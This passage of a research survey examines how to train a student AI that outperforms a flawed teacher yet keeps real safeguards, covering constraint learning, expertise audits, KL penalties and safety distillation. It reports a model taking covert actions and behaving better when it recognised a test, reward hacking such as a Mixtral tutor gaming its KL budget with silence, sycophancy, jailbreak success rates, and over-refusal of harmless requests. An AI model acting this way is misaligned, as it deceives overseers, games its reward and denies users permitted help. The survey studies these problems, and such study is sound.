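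Given enough tasks, the guarantee extends to new tasks from the same distribution, with some extra error in both reward and safety. Each halving of that extra error requires four times as many tasks, so guaranteeing the right behaviour on a log that appears once in 2,000 tasks would take a huge number of them.

Kim and colleagues also tested a flawed teacher by adding random noise to the actions of a demonstrator that controlled a simulated four-legged robot under a limit on its speed or position. The recovered limit was no longer exact, but the student earned more than the noisy demonstrator and was just as safe. However, this flaw was easy to remove because random noise changes the teacher's actions differently each time, unlike a habit such as slow editing, which looks the same in every recording.

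### Mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

The game requires the engineer to know what reward the teacher was pursuing. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid this by permitting only mixtures of what safe demonstrators have already done. They describe each demonstrated policy $\pi_i$ by a list $f(\pi_i)$ of its average features, such as speed or distance from other cars. The student may use any policy whose features are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones:

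$$f(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i f(\pi_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

If each safety limit has the form $\phi \cdot f(\pi) \le \xi$, every such mixture is safe, because a weighted average of numbers that are at most $\xi$ is also at most $\xi$. Lindner and colleagues show that the set of these mixtures is the largest set certain to be safe, because for any policy outside it, some possible constraint fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy.

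In grid worlds with limits on how often an agent may enter certain cells, their method always stayed safe, while methods that tried to build the limits into the reward did not. In a driving simulator, the demonstrators only turned left or right at a junction. The student learned to drive straight on safely, because it had to match a mixture of their averages rather than replay their routes. It needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When the search found no permitted policy, the car waited before the junction.

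Kim and colleagues object that a student confined to mixtures may do extremely badly on a new task. The driving result partly answers this, at least in a simple simulator, but the objection is serious when the teacher is flawed. The server assistant takes one snapshot per database change in every recording, so every mixture does too, which is good. The assistant also edits files slowly in every recording, so if editing time is one of the features, every mixture is slow as well. The engineer could leave editing time out of the features, but only after deciding that it has nothing to do with safety.

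### A safety margin that fits the teacher

A more capable student may need less room to avoid failure than its teacher did. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning finds all the states from which failure is inevitable for that particular teacher, rather than just the failure itself. If the teacher drives a car through a forest, the learned constraint covers the trees and the ground around each tree where that car could no longer swerve in time.

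Qadri and colleagues confirmed this with two simulated cars and a round obstacle. The learned no-go area was larger for the less agile car, which couldn't turn or change speed as much. An agile student that learned from this car's demonstrations would be safe but would stay further from the obstacle than necessary. They suggest learning a constraint from each of several teachers with different abilities and keeping only the area that all of them avoid.

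Suppose the server assistant needs two hours to restore a database and never starts a change less than two hours before the morning rush. A student that can restore a database in one minute would inherit the two-hour margin. The teacher's habit was not a mistake, but the student needs a much smaller margin.

Other recent work makes the approach more practical. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) applies Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to control barrier functions, a standard tool for keeping a machine within safe limits. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats a language model's choice of words as a series of decisions and learns limits on them from data. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*,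 seek a balance between caution and high-reward behaviour that may include unsafe steps. This compromise may be sensible when a mistake would cause only a scratch, but it is dangerous when a mistake could destroy a database.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a program that infers hidden constraints from safe demonstrations alone, without a simulator. The program first learns to predict what each action will do. It then makes small changes to the demonstrator's actions and treats any change that it predicts would have earned more reward as probably forbidden. On five simulated robot tasks, students trained this way broke the hidden constraint 35–97% less often than students trained with an earlier method, which also used 200,000 steps of possibly unsafe data. On one task, average violations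 fell from 82 to 15 steps in 1,000, with slightly higher reward.

### Why incompetence looks like caution

Zhang, Chou and Chiu justify their method with a lemma. If no permitted behaviour earns more reward than the demonstrator's, any behaviour that does must break a constraint. They don't expect the assumption to hold exactly in practice and treat extra reward only as a sign that something is probably forbidden.

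The assumption is false for a flawed teacher. Engineers train a better student because the teacher misses permitted ways of earning more, so an alternative that earns more might be dangerous or might be the improvement they want.

All four of the server assistant's habits lower its reward, so inverse constraint learning could infer four constraints and treat fast editing as just as dangerous as skipping a snapshot. Adding more tasks doesn't help, because the assistant edits slowly in all of them.

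One remedy would be to allow for some incompetence in the teacher. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) infers rewards from several imperfect demonstrators, given a declared limit on how far each one falls short of optimal performance. A similar limit could stop an engineer from inferring a constraint from every small inefficiency. But a snapshot and the slow editing routine each take 2 minutes, so under any such limit the engineer would have to attribute either both or neither to incompetence.

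Using several teachers is more promising. If another assistant edits files quickly and nothing goes wrong, fast editing is probably allowed. But these methods assume the demonstrations are safe. If failures are as rare as in the earlier example, a third assistant could skip every snapshot and would probably get through 500 changes unharmed. Its records would look safe, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that snapshots are optional.

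The engineer also has to know what the teacher was trying to achieve. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint or pursuing a reward, and they assume the reward is known. If the assistant's slow routine produces neater files and the engineer's reward doesn't include neatness, the routine will look like a safety rule. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) also criticizes the assumption of a known reward. It learns instead from people's preferences, which it treats as an unknown mixture of several goals.

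These errors mainly limit how much the student improves on its teacher. A student that treats every one of the teacher's habits as a constraint will be slow and refuse too much, but it won't be much less safe than the teacher.

### Do the teacher's judgments predict outcomes?

A different test looks for knowledge that the records lack, like the broken leg that Meehl's equation had no variable for. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, call the recorded inputs $X$, the expert's judgment $\hat Y$ and the actual outcome $Y$. If the expert knows nothing useful beyond the inputs, then among cases with the same inputs the judgment is unrelated to the outcome:

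$$H_0:\quad Y \perp \hat Y \mid X$$

They test this hypothesis by swapping judgments:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin, and on heads swap the expert's two judgments.
3. Work out how many judgments are now wrong.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the shuffled judgments do at least as well as the real ones, with ties counting half.

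If the expert was only using the recorded inputs, or guessing, shuffling the judgments makes no difference on average. If the real judgments beat nearly all the shuffled ones, the expert must have known something beyond the recorded inputs. The engineer doesn't need to model the expert or identify the extra knowledge to run the test.

Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to judge each patient's risk and decide whom to admit. A standard score estimates the same risk from nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure. A decision counted as correct if the doctor admitted a patient who went on to need urgent treatment, die or return within 30 days, or sent home a patient to whom none of these happened.

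| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Share of bad outcomes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Patients scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Patients scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The score is more accurate than the doctors, but the doctors seem to have known something it leaves out. Among 1,808 pairs of patients, most of them identical on all nine facts in the score, swapping the doctors' decisions between the two patients changed the number of errors in only 70 pairs. It added errors in 66 of those and removed errors in 4, which would be extremely unlikely if the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine facts. They may have considered whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and aren't part of the score.

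An engineer who compared only accuracy would have replaced the doctors and lost this knowledge. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) describes a way to keep it by grouping the cases that an algorithm can't tell apart and using the expert's judgment to predict outcomes within each group.

### Rare outcomes and prevented ones

A pair can count for or against the expert only if both the outcomes and the judgments differ. The emergency departments suited this test because about 42% of patients had a bad outcome. A pair counts in the server assistant's favour if the assistant stopped before a change that would have been a disaster and went ahead with a similar change that was fine.

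If every informative pair favours the assistant, three pairs give a p-value of 1/16 (about 0.06) and four give 1/32 (about 0.03), so the engineer needs at least four to pass the usual 5% threshold. If 1 change in 2,000 is dangerous, getting four pairs takes about 8,000 changes, even if the assistant catches every dangerous one and someone correctly works out what would have happened each time.

Without someone to do that, a safeguard that works can look harmful. Suppose there are five dangerous changes, and the assistant stops four of them and misses one. The records show no disaster after any of the four stops, and a disaster after the change it missed. Whenever a stopped change is compared with the missed one, the assistant appears to have stopped the wrong change, so swapping its two judgments reduces the number of apparent errors. Alur and colleagues list this as an important limitation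 of their method, which doesn't allow for judgments that affect the outcome. The problem was smaller in their data, because a different specialist usually decided on urgent treatment and the records showed which of the discharged patients came back.

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to actions, using a study of college advisers. It checks whether an adviser's actions predict students' later results in a way that administrative data can't explain. The paper treats such a link as necessary for expertly targeted advice, but the link doesn't prove that the advice was expertly targeted, since the advice itself may have changed the results.

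The test also depends on which recorded inputs $X$ includes. If $X$ includes the full text of every log, almost no two cases match, and any sign the assistant responds to is already in $X$. The engineer would do better to match changes by a few facts, such as their size, the time of day and the service affected. A positive result would then show that the assistant gets useful information from the rest of the log or from another source.

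### Knowledge that changes no decision

An expert can pass this test and still not be worth consulting. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that extra knowledge is useful only if it would change what someone does. Let $a$ be the best action without the expert, $b_h$ the probabilities of the possible outcomes after hearing the expert's judgment $h$, $r_a$ the rewards of action $a$ under each outcome, and $V(b_h)$ the expected reward of the best action at that point. Then

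$$\text{value of consulting the expert} = \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[\,V(b_h) - r_a\cdot b_h\,\bigr]$$

They call the quantity in brackets *boundary regret*, because it is zero unless the judgment moves the probabilities across the boundary where a different action becomes best. The formula holds because the updated probabilities, averaged over everything the expert might say, equal the original ones, so the expected reward of always choosing $a$ doesn't change.

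For example, the server assistant's break-even point is a 0.5% chance of danger. If 1 database change in 2,000 is dangerous, the student should carry on unless it gets a warning. Suppose the teacher flags 90% of dangerous changes, along with some safe ones.

| | 2% of safe changes flagged | 10% of safe changes flagged | 10% flagged, disaster costs 12,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger after a flag | 2.2% | 0.45% | 0.45% |
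| Chance needed to justify stopping | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Time saved per change by using the flags | 2.1 minutes | None | 2.4 minutes |

In the middle column, a flag raises the probability of danger about ninefold, so the teacher's flags are clearly informative, but the student should still carry on every time it sees one. If a disaster is twice as bad, the student should obey the same flags.

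Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in real data from five radiologists and an X-ray model. They studied each radiologist's readings for five chest conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs, and treated the majority view of the other four as the truth. They checked whether the readings that most improved the model's predictions were also the ones that mattered most for the decision.

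| Chance of disease needed to justify treatment | Average correlation | Combinations in which the radiologist could change a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.48 | 25 of 25 |
| 1/6 | −0.05 | 25 of 25 |
| 5/6 | −0.11 | 7 of 25 |

At a threshold of 5/6, 97% of the strongest disagreements between radiologist and model would have changed nothing. When people could review only a tenth of the cases and the threshold was 1/2, choosing cases by boundary regret improved the results nearly twice as much as choosing them by the radiologist's extra predictive knowledge.

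This is a sound objection to using the expertise test as the only reason to keep a human or a teacher's habit. But calculating boundary regret requires knowing the probabilities and losses. In one simulated check, multiplying or dividing the estimated odds by about 2.7 produced false positives in up to half of cases. An engineer's estimate of the odds of a rare disaster could easily be wrong by more than that. A flag that is useless at today's estimate may become useful when the estimate changes, so a boundary regret of zero is a weak reason to erase the knowledge from a student.

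### Other signs of a real safeguard

One sign that a precaution reflects safety knowledge is that the teacher keeps it across very different tasks. Kim and colleagues' maze is good evidence that this test helps to distinguish real limits from places the teacher had no reason to visit. The test doesn't distinguish safeguards from ingrained habits, because those also persist across tasks.

Another sign is that the teacher takes more care when there is more to lose. At a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, a 2-minute snapshot saves time on average only if a failure would otherwise take more than 4,000 minutes to fix. A teacher that snapshots the customer database but not a test database that can be rebuilt in ten minutes is behaving as if it understands the risk, whereas one that refuses to run "kill" even on an empty test server is not. This sign can also mislead in both directions, since people perform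 useless rituals before important events, and a useful precaution may be quick enough to take everywhere without thinking.

A history of accidents can explain why a habit exists. Railway, for instance, now delays deletions made through its programming interface because of the PocketOS incident. Such a record shows that the danger was real, but not that the precaution works or that the danger still exists after years of other changes. The experiments described above don't test accident history or sensitivity to stakes, so the case for using either rests on argument.

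The most direct evidence comes from removing the habit and seeing what happens, as the medical trials that overturned established practices did. An engineer can do this on a copy of a server, making 1 change in 20 fail on purpose to get about 25 failures in 500 changes rather than waiting for rare ones. The experiment doesn't measure how often real changes fail. But if it confirms that a failure takes up 6,000 more minutes without a snapshot, a 2-minute snapshot is worth taking whenever more than 1 in 3,000 real changes fail.

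Removing a habit in simulation only tests for dangers that the simulation contains. In Anwar and colleagues' example, the simulator had no lion, so an engineer who removed the detour there would have found that the robot arrived sooner and came to no harm. Zhang, Chou and Chiu's method has a similar limitation, because the program that predicts the results of its simulated alternatives was trained only on safe behaviour. The method marks an alternative as forbidden because it earns more, not because the simulation shows any damage.

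### Sorting the four habits

The table shows what an engineer should expect from these tests for the server assistant.

| Habit | Gives up reward? | Expertise test | Removing it on a copy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot before every change | Yes | No result, because it always takes one | Failed changes become disasters | Keep |
| Slow editing | Yes | No result, because it never edits any other way | Only the time changes | Drop |
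| Refusing "kill" | Yes | No extra knowledge, because the wording decides | Nearly every command is harmless | Drop |
| Stopping at odd logs | Yes | Could show extra knowledge, given enough outcomes | May miss dangers that the copy lacks | Keep for now |

The reward test gives the same result for all four, so it can't tell them apart on its own. The expertise test can't assess a habit that never varies, even one as valuable as taking snapshots. For "kill", it shows only that the refusals depend on a recorded word. A rule based on recorded facts can still be good, so the engineer has to run the refused commands on a copy to find out that this one is bad. If a few turn out to be dangerous, such as one that ends the database process, the student needs a rule about those processes rather than about the word.

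The unexplained stops are the hardest to judge. The engineer could investigate each one, along with similar changes where the assistant carried on, and try to establish what would have happened without the stop. To be 95% confident that the share of justified stops is below the break-even rate of 1 in 200, the engineer would have to investigate about 600 stops and find none that were justified. An odd log appears about once in 2,000 tasks, so collecting 600 stops would take 1.2 million tasks. Keeping the habit in the meantime adds 30 minutes per stop, which averages less than a second per task.

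## How can a student be trained to exceed its teacher and keep the safeguards?

Suppose the engineer has sorted the server assistant's habits and wants a faster student that still takes snapshots and stops when logs look odd. The usual way to improve on a teacher is reinforcement learning, in which the student tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. To keep the student from changing too much, engineers often add a *KL penalty*, which lowers its reward as its output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, here the teacher.

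### One penalty for every departure

In a given situation, let $t(a)$ and $\pi(a)$ be the probabilities that teacher and student give to action $a$, and let $R(a)$ be its reward. The student maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{t(a)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the teacher. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. The student's probabilities must add up to 1, so add the term $\mu\,(\sum_a \pi(a) - 1)$, where $\mu$ is a Lagrange multiplier. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

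$$R(a) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{t(a)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,t(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal student multiplies the teacher's probability of each action by $e^{R(a)/\beta}$ and rescales. For any two actions, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{t(a)}{t(b)}\;e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

*GARDO* (2025) uses this ratio to explain how the penalty can fail to correct a mistake in the reward. If the reference model assigns two outputs the same probability, the student will assign more probability to the one with the higher measured reward, even if that output is worse.

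Suppose the teacher skips the snapshot once in 1,000 times, and skipping earns 1 extra unit of reward because it saves time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of skipping grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the student skips 96% of the time. At $\beta = 0.5$, the odds grow by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, and the student skips 0.7% of the time. Most of this drop occurs by $\beta = 0.2$, where the student skips 13% of the time.

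Now suppose that editing files quickly also earns 1 extra unit. The result depends on how often the teacher already does it.

| $\beta$ | Skips the snapshot (teacher: 0.1%) | Edits quickly (teacher: 0.1%) | Edits quickly (teacher: 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 5% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 45% |

If the teacher is equally consistent about a safeguard and a useless habit, the student keeps both or drops both at every value of $\beta$. A medium penalty preserves the safeguard and removes the useless habit only if the teacher is less consistent about the useless habit.

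The penalty can also fail to preserve a safeguard. If the teacher stops at an ambiguous log 30% of the time and carrying on earns 1 extra unit, then at $\beta = 0.5$ the student stops only 5% of the time, even though that penalty is strong enough to protect the snapshots. The penalty protects a habit more strongly when the teacher shows it more consistently, regardless of what the habit prevents. A tacit judgment can easily look inconsistent to a model that doesn't detect the sign that prompts it.

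### Changing the reward or the place of the penalty

The penalty would matter less if dropping the safeguard brought no reward. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that the optimal policy is exactly as safe as the reference model if safety and success are statistically independent under that model. Independence is plausible for mathematics and programming exercises, where a program checks the answer and harmful replies receive no reward. In their experiments on such tasks, models reasoned better after training and were at least as safe as before on five sets of harmful prompts.

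The condition fails for the server assistant because skipping snapshots raises its score. For such cases, Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case limit on the change in safety, equal to the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. In the snapshot example at $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is about 30, which is uninformative because the share of safe actions can't change by more than 1.

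A more direct solution is to penalize the student for each skipped snapshot. With a penalty of 1.2 units, skipping loses 0.2 units overall, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the student skips about once in 7,400 times. It still edits quickly 96% of the time, so the engineer gets the improvement and keeps the safeguard. *IR³* (2026) describes a way to set such a penalty automatically, raising it when measured misbehaviour exceeds a ceiling and lowering it otherwise. But somebody, or a method for learning constraints, must first identify what to penalize.

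An engineer who only suspects a danger can make the reward pessimistic. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward $r$ as uncertain and replace it with

$$\tilde r = -\beta\,\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr]$$

Suppose the engineer thinks that skipping a snapshot is worth 1 unit with probability 0.999 and −10 units with probability 0.001. The average is 0.99, so ordinary training encourages skipping. At $\beta = 0.5$, the pessimistic value is −6.5, and the student practically never skips. But the student will also keep the slow editing routine if the engineer can't rule out a similar danger there.

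It also helps to penalize the right thing. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits how much a model can learn, and instead uses gradient regularization to steer training towards regions where the reward is accurate. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, use a KL penalty to preserve a chosen persona, such as the helpful assistant a model plays by default. This reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward through unintended shortcuts, from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every system prompt they tested, and the models kept their gains in accuracy.

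### When the reference is only an imitation

The methods described so far penalise the student for departing from the actual teacher. If the teacher is a person, the engineer has only recordings, and must train a model on them to imitate the person and use that model as the reference.

Suppose a person took a snapshot before every one of 500 database changes and would never skip one. A penalty for diverging from that person's behavior would rule out skipping, since the penalty becomes infinite when $t(a) = 0$. But a careful imitator can't conclude "never" from 500 examples. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such estimates, puts the probability of a skip at 1 in 502. At $\beta = 0.1$, a student trained with that imitator as its reference skips 98% of the time.

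Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that an ideal imitator has this problem in every new kind of situation. Their imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the recorded behaviour and gives more weight to shorter programs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that fits the recordings, and an event that has never happened, such as the company's first use of a new kind of database.
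2. Write a variant that behaves identically until the event and then does whatever earns the most reward. The recordings can't distinguish the two programs.
3. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the variant is only slightly longer, so the imitator must give it some weight.
4. A student that behaves like the variant after the event therefore pays a limited, one-off penalty, even if the person would never have behaved that way.

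More recordings help very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep happening. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. It played a tutor talking to a pupil, also played by Mixtral, and earned reward when the pupil's replies sounded positive. They gave the tutor a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation because an ordinary penalty was either too weak to have an effect or so strong that the tutor learned nothing. With a budget of 20, the tutor learned to send empty replies. The pupil then did the same, and the reward model scored its silence as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The tutor used most of its budget on the first few empty replies. After that, the original Mixtral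 also assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget.

GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to those with a budget of 20 89% of the time, and to those with a budget of 10 85% of the time. The tutor was silent at least as often in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a low average penalty per word is little reassurance.

The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and the experiment doesn't confirm all of it. The theorem requires a behaviour that is simple because it earns the most reward, but silence was simple for a different reason. Still, the experiment shows that a student can stay close to an imitation of people while doing something people hardly ever do.

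### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models of an operator disagree about a strange log:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
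| Stop | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.9 |

The imitator assigns the leftover probability to asking a person. If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A student kept close to the imitator is then guaranteed to be at least as close to the person, and is forbidden from doing anything the person would never do. This would protect a tacit safeguard without anyone having to explain it.

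The imitator asks for help less and less often, but nobody has a practical way to build it. Cohen and colleagues also accept that it may limit how far a student can surpass people, and they aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

Commenters on the forum LessWrong discussed that limit under a post of the same name, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One objected that the plan stops working once someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves, which requires a more direct definition of good and bad. Another replied that if past rewards are a good enough guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. A third disagreed, because people can reward a chess win or a cure for malaria without recognising the intermediate steps as something they might do.

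The third commenter is right about goals that people can check. But rewarding the result treats a safe new method the same as one that has been lucky so far, as with the 500 tasks without a snapshot. The student needs freedom in how it works and restrictions on particular actions, and a general measure of similarity to human behavior doesn't separate the two.

### Playing better while staying close to human play

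In board games, a student can stay close to human play and still become much stronger. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) started with networks trained to imitate human players and added search, which looks ahead before choosing a move. A setting controlled how much the search relied on the human-trained network. They measured how often the program's preferred move matched the move a person had made.

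| | Imitation only | Best mixture | Least weight on imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, players rated 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go, professional games | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

With some settings, the program matched human moves more often than the imitation network did and won over 90% of its games against that network. Strong players also look ahead, so an imitator without search makes mistakes they wouldn't.

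Jacob and colleagues developed piKL, a search method with an explicit KL penalty, for no-press Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players must cooperate without talking. With a strong penalty, piKL predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weak penalty, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and also predicted human moves better.

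*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended this to training by self-play. Its agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as staying close to human habits but can depart further from those habits itself. In a tournament of 200 games against 62 people, its two versions averaged 27% and 26% of the points (an equal share would be 14%). They ranked first and third among players with at least five games. DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data, averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best human players.

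These results are good evidence against a general trade-off between strength and closeness to people. But in Diplomacy, an agent that ignores human conventions loses the cooperation of the people it plays with, so staying close to those conventions improves its score. An agent working on a server gets no such reward for keeping a snapshot. The share of moves that match human play would also barely change if a program lost a rarely needed precaution.

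### Correcting only the words of a refusal

Several methods from 2026 correct particular safety behaviours and leave the rest of the student alone. *SafeSteer* does this with an extremely cautious teacher:

1. It compares a model's internal activity on 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing.
2. It adds that direction to the activity of a copy of the model. The copy refuses almost everything and becomes the teacher.
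3. It finds the 50 tokens, or word pieces, whose probability the added direction raises most consistently. These include words such as "illegal" and "harmful".
4. The student answers 100 harmful requests, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's for those 50 tokens only.

The student never trains on the teacher's refusals of harmless requests, which helps explain why it doesn't copy them. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over seven tests, and the general ability score, averaged over five tests.

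| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 4.6% → 1.6% | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 |

For Qwen2.5, the paper reports an average of 1.48% after training, but its seven test results average 1.6%. The gains are large for the Qwen models and small for the Llama models. When the researchers applied the penalty to every token, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's average on mathematics and programming fell from 44.9 to 41.1.

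The method depends heavily on the choice of tokens. When the researchers chose them from text by the ordinary Llama 3 model instead of the cautious copy, most were line breaks. The student learned to insert blank lines, and the success rate of attacks rose from 1% to 75% on one test. The method also needs a model that can already refuse. A model that stops at an odd log without explanation may not use any typical refusal words, so a list of such words could miss this behavior.

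### Correcting the student's own answers

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe OPSA, a method in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the student. The teacher's prompt includes an extra instruction encouraging it to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. The student is given only the request and writes its own answer. At each token of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Most of the correction falls on the first few words, which determine whether the model helps or refuses.

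The instruction was chosen from 30 candidates by measuring how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. In a comparison of three instructions on three models, the instructions that did this more often also produced safer students.

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 66% → 15% | 1.7% → 6.4% | 51.7 → 48.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 49% → 4% | 0.2% → 11.9% | 71.4 → 72.0 |
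| Qwen3, 8B | 27% → 2% | 0.8% → 6.2% | 84.0 → 86.6 |
| R1-Distill, 1.5B | 73% → 32% | 0.7% → 6.3% | 61.2 → 60.9 |
| R1-Distill, 8B | 55% → 9% | 0.3% → 4.1% | 73.0 → 71.8 |

Reasoning changed little in most models, but all five refused more harmless requests than before. Fu and colleagues mainly compare OPSA with ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers the model wrote itself. On average, OPSA scored 4 points higher on a combined measure of safety and unnecessary refusals, and 3 points higher on reasoning.

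Some attacks still worked against models trained with OPSA. For three of the five models, an attacker that revised its requests after each failure did better against the OPSA version than against the ordinarily fine-tuned one. On the largest Qwen model, human-written attack prompts succeeded only 0.7% of the time, but at least one of them worked for 62% of the harmful behaviours tested, so a low average success rate can hide weaknesses that someone will eventually find.

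### Training the student to ignore pressure

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) also uses a copy of the student as the teacher, but gives each a different version of a request. To reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, the teacher gets a multiple-choice question, and the student gets the same question with a remark such as "THE ANSWER IS C". The student answers, and training raises or lowers the probability of each token in its answer according to the probability the teacher assigns that token without the remark.

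Across three models, the students trained for consistency gave the user's wrong answer 8.1% of the time on average, compared with 15.4% before training and 11.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. For one model, gpt-oss-20b, ordinary fine-tuning for this task lowered scores on three tests of general ability by 15 to 35 percentage points, while consistency training lowered them by about 7 points at most.

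The same method taught models to refuse harmful requests disguised as role-play. A second model, trained to attack each student, succeeded only about 1% of the time. Against students trained by ordinary fine-tuning, the paper reports an average success rate of 13% in the abstract but 5% in the results.

This approach suits a tacit safeguard because nobody has to explain the behaviour. An engineer could show the old assistant an odd log, show the student the same log with "the customer needs this in five minutes" added, and train the student to stop wherever the old assistant stops. The engineer would have to choose the additions carefully, because the student should take some of them into account, such as a message explaining that a planned test made the log odd.

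Han and colleagues warn that the training is only as good as the teacher's behaviour on the clean version. In all three methods, the teacher is a copy of the model being trained, so the experiments measure how much ability a model loses when it becomes safer and don't test a student that has overtaken a different teacher. An engineer could train the student for speed first and then use one of these methods to restore its safeguards, but would have to check that the student stayed fast.

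### Writing the rules down

If the engineer can state a safeguard, the student doesn't have to infer it from examples. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model on a written safety policy. A model first answers requests while it can see the relevant part of the policy, reasoning about how the policy applies. A second model, which also sees the policy, selects the best answers. Training then teaches the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without seeing the policy. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scores the model's answers. OpenAI reported that this made its models harder to trick into harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

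OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, later used the method to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In 2025 they reported that the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model. Some of that improvement may not carry over to real use, because the trained model recognised more often that it was being tested, and it behaved better when it recognised this.

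Han and colleagues applied consistency training to written safety facts, such as the rule that children under two shouldn't eat whole cherry tomatoes. The teacher saw the relevant fact and the student didn't, so the student had to learn to bring it up unprompted. They then tested the students on facts from areas of safety that weren't in the training data. Two of the three models did better than after ordinary fine-tuning, and the third did about as well. The student can therefore learn a general habit of mentioning dangers it knows about, but the method doesn't teach it about new dangers. One model's score on handling harmless requests also fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

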